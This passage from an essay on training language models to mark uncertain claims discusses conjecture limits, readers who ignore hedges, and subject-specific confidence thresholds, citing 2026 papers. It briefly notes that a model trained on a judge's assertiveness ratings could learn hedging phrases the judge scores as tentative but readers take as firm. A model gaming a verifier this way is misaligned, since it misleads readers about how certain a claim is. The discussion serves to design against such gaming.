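Limiting the number of conjectures would help. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows ambiguous phrases in proportion to the caption's length. Beyond that, it multiplies the reward by a discount that quickly becomes severe. But a limit doesn't distinguish good conjectures from bad ones, so the model could still use its whole allowance on conjectures like the plane crash. It would be better to require a reason for each conjecture and check that the corpus supports the reason. For example, the model might conjecture that there is lead in the mud because a smelter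 once stood upstream, but it would struggle to find a supported reason for the plane crash.

**Readers who ignore hedges.** Suppose that readers who notice the marking check a conjecture before relying on it, so a false one costs them nothing, but that a share *h* of readers treat it as fact. The threshold for accepting a silent claim then falls from *L*/(*L* + *B*) to

*hL*/(*hL* + *B*)

With *L* = 9*B*, a conjecture that is 77% likely to be true is acceptable if fewer than about 36% of readers ignore the marking, while one that is 32% likely is acceptable only if fewer than about 5% do. Marking can therefore make some claims acceptable that would be too risky to assert, but the developer has to measure *h* with real users. Readers probably ignore the marking more often when they are in a hurry or copy one sentence out of a long answer.

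The reward also depends on whether the verifier recognises a conjecture. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) has a language model rate the assertiveness of a statement from 0 to 1. Its instructions describe "likely" as more assertive than "probable", a distinction that many readers wouldn't make. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedging expressions and the range of confidence each conveys, but the ratings come from language models rather than people. A model trained on such scores could learn to use phrases that the judge rates as tentative but a reader takes as firm.

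A fixed label, such as "Unconfirmed:", would avoid most of this, because a simple program can detect it. Liu and Wang instead print the model's confidence as a number next to each claim, and a developer can compare that number with how often such claims are true. Either method would make an answer less pleasant to read but much harder to misjudge.

### Stricter rules for some subjects

A developer could instead vary the rule by subject, as the FTC does for health claims. If *L*/*B* were 9 for medical advice and 1 for film trivia, the thresholds would be 90% and 50%.

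This doesn't necessarily take a separate model for each subject. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises rewards like those of TruthRL because they build in one fixed attitude to risk. It trains a model to answer or abstain according to a confidence target that the user gives in the prompt. This may be difficult, since the paper reports that an earlier method with the same aim failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. Liu and Wang's method is simpler to adjust, because without retraining the model, a developer can raise the confidence a claim needs to stay in the final answer. That makes answers more accurate but less complete, and how well it works depends on how reliable the confidence scores are.

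Rules that vary by subject don't depend on readers noticing a hedge, which is an advantage when a mistake could injure someone. But subject is a crude guide to harm. "The heart has four chambers" is a medical claim that hardly needs special care, while a question about cooking can become a medical one if the user mentions an allergy. A biography may contain both a harmless birthday and an accusation of fraud. Judging the possible harm of each claim would be more accurate, though the verifier could misjudge that too.

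Strict rules also reject more true claims where the evidence is thin. In the example with poor coverage, a threshold of 90% rejects 49 of the 70 true claims. For a common illness, the literature probably supports most of what a patient needs to know, so a strict rule excludes little of it. For a rare disease, the same rule could leave a doctor with almost nothing, even though an unconfirmed suggestion might be worth testing.

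The two kinds of rule therefore work better together. A claim's subject can set *L*, though its possible harm is a better basis, and its wording can determine whether it needs support. A medical system for the public might make only supported claims and otherwise refer people to a doctor, while a version for specialists could also offer conjectures, labeled as such, with its reasons for each.
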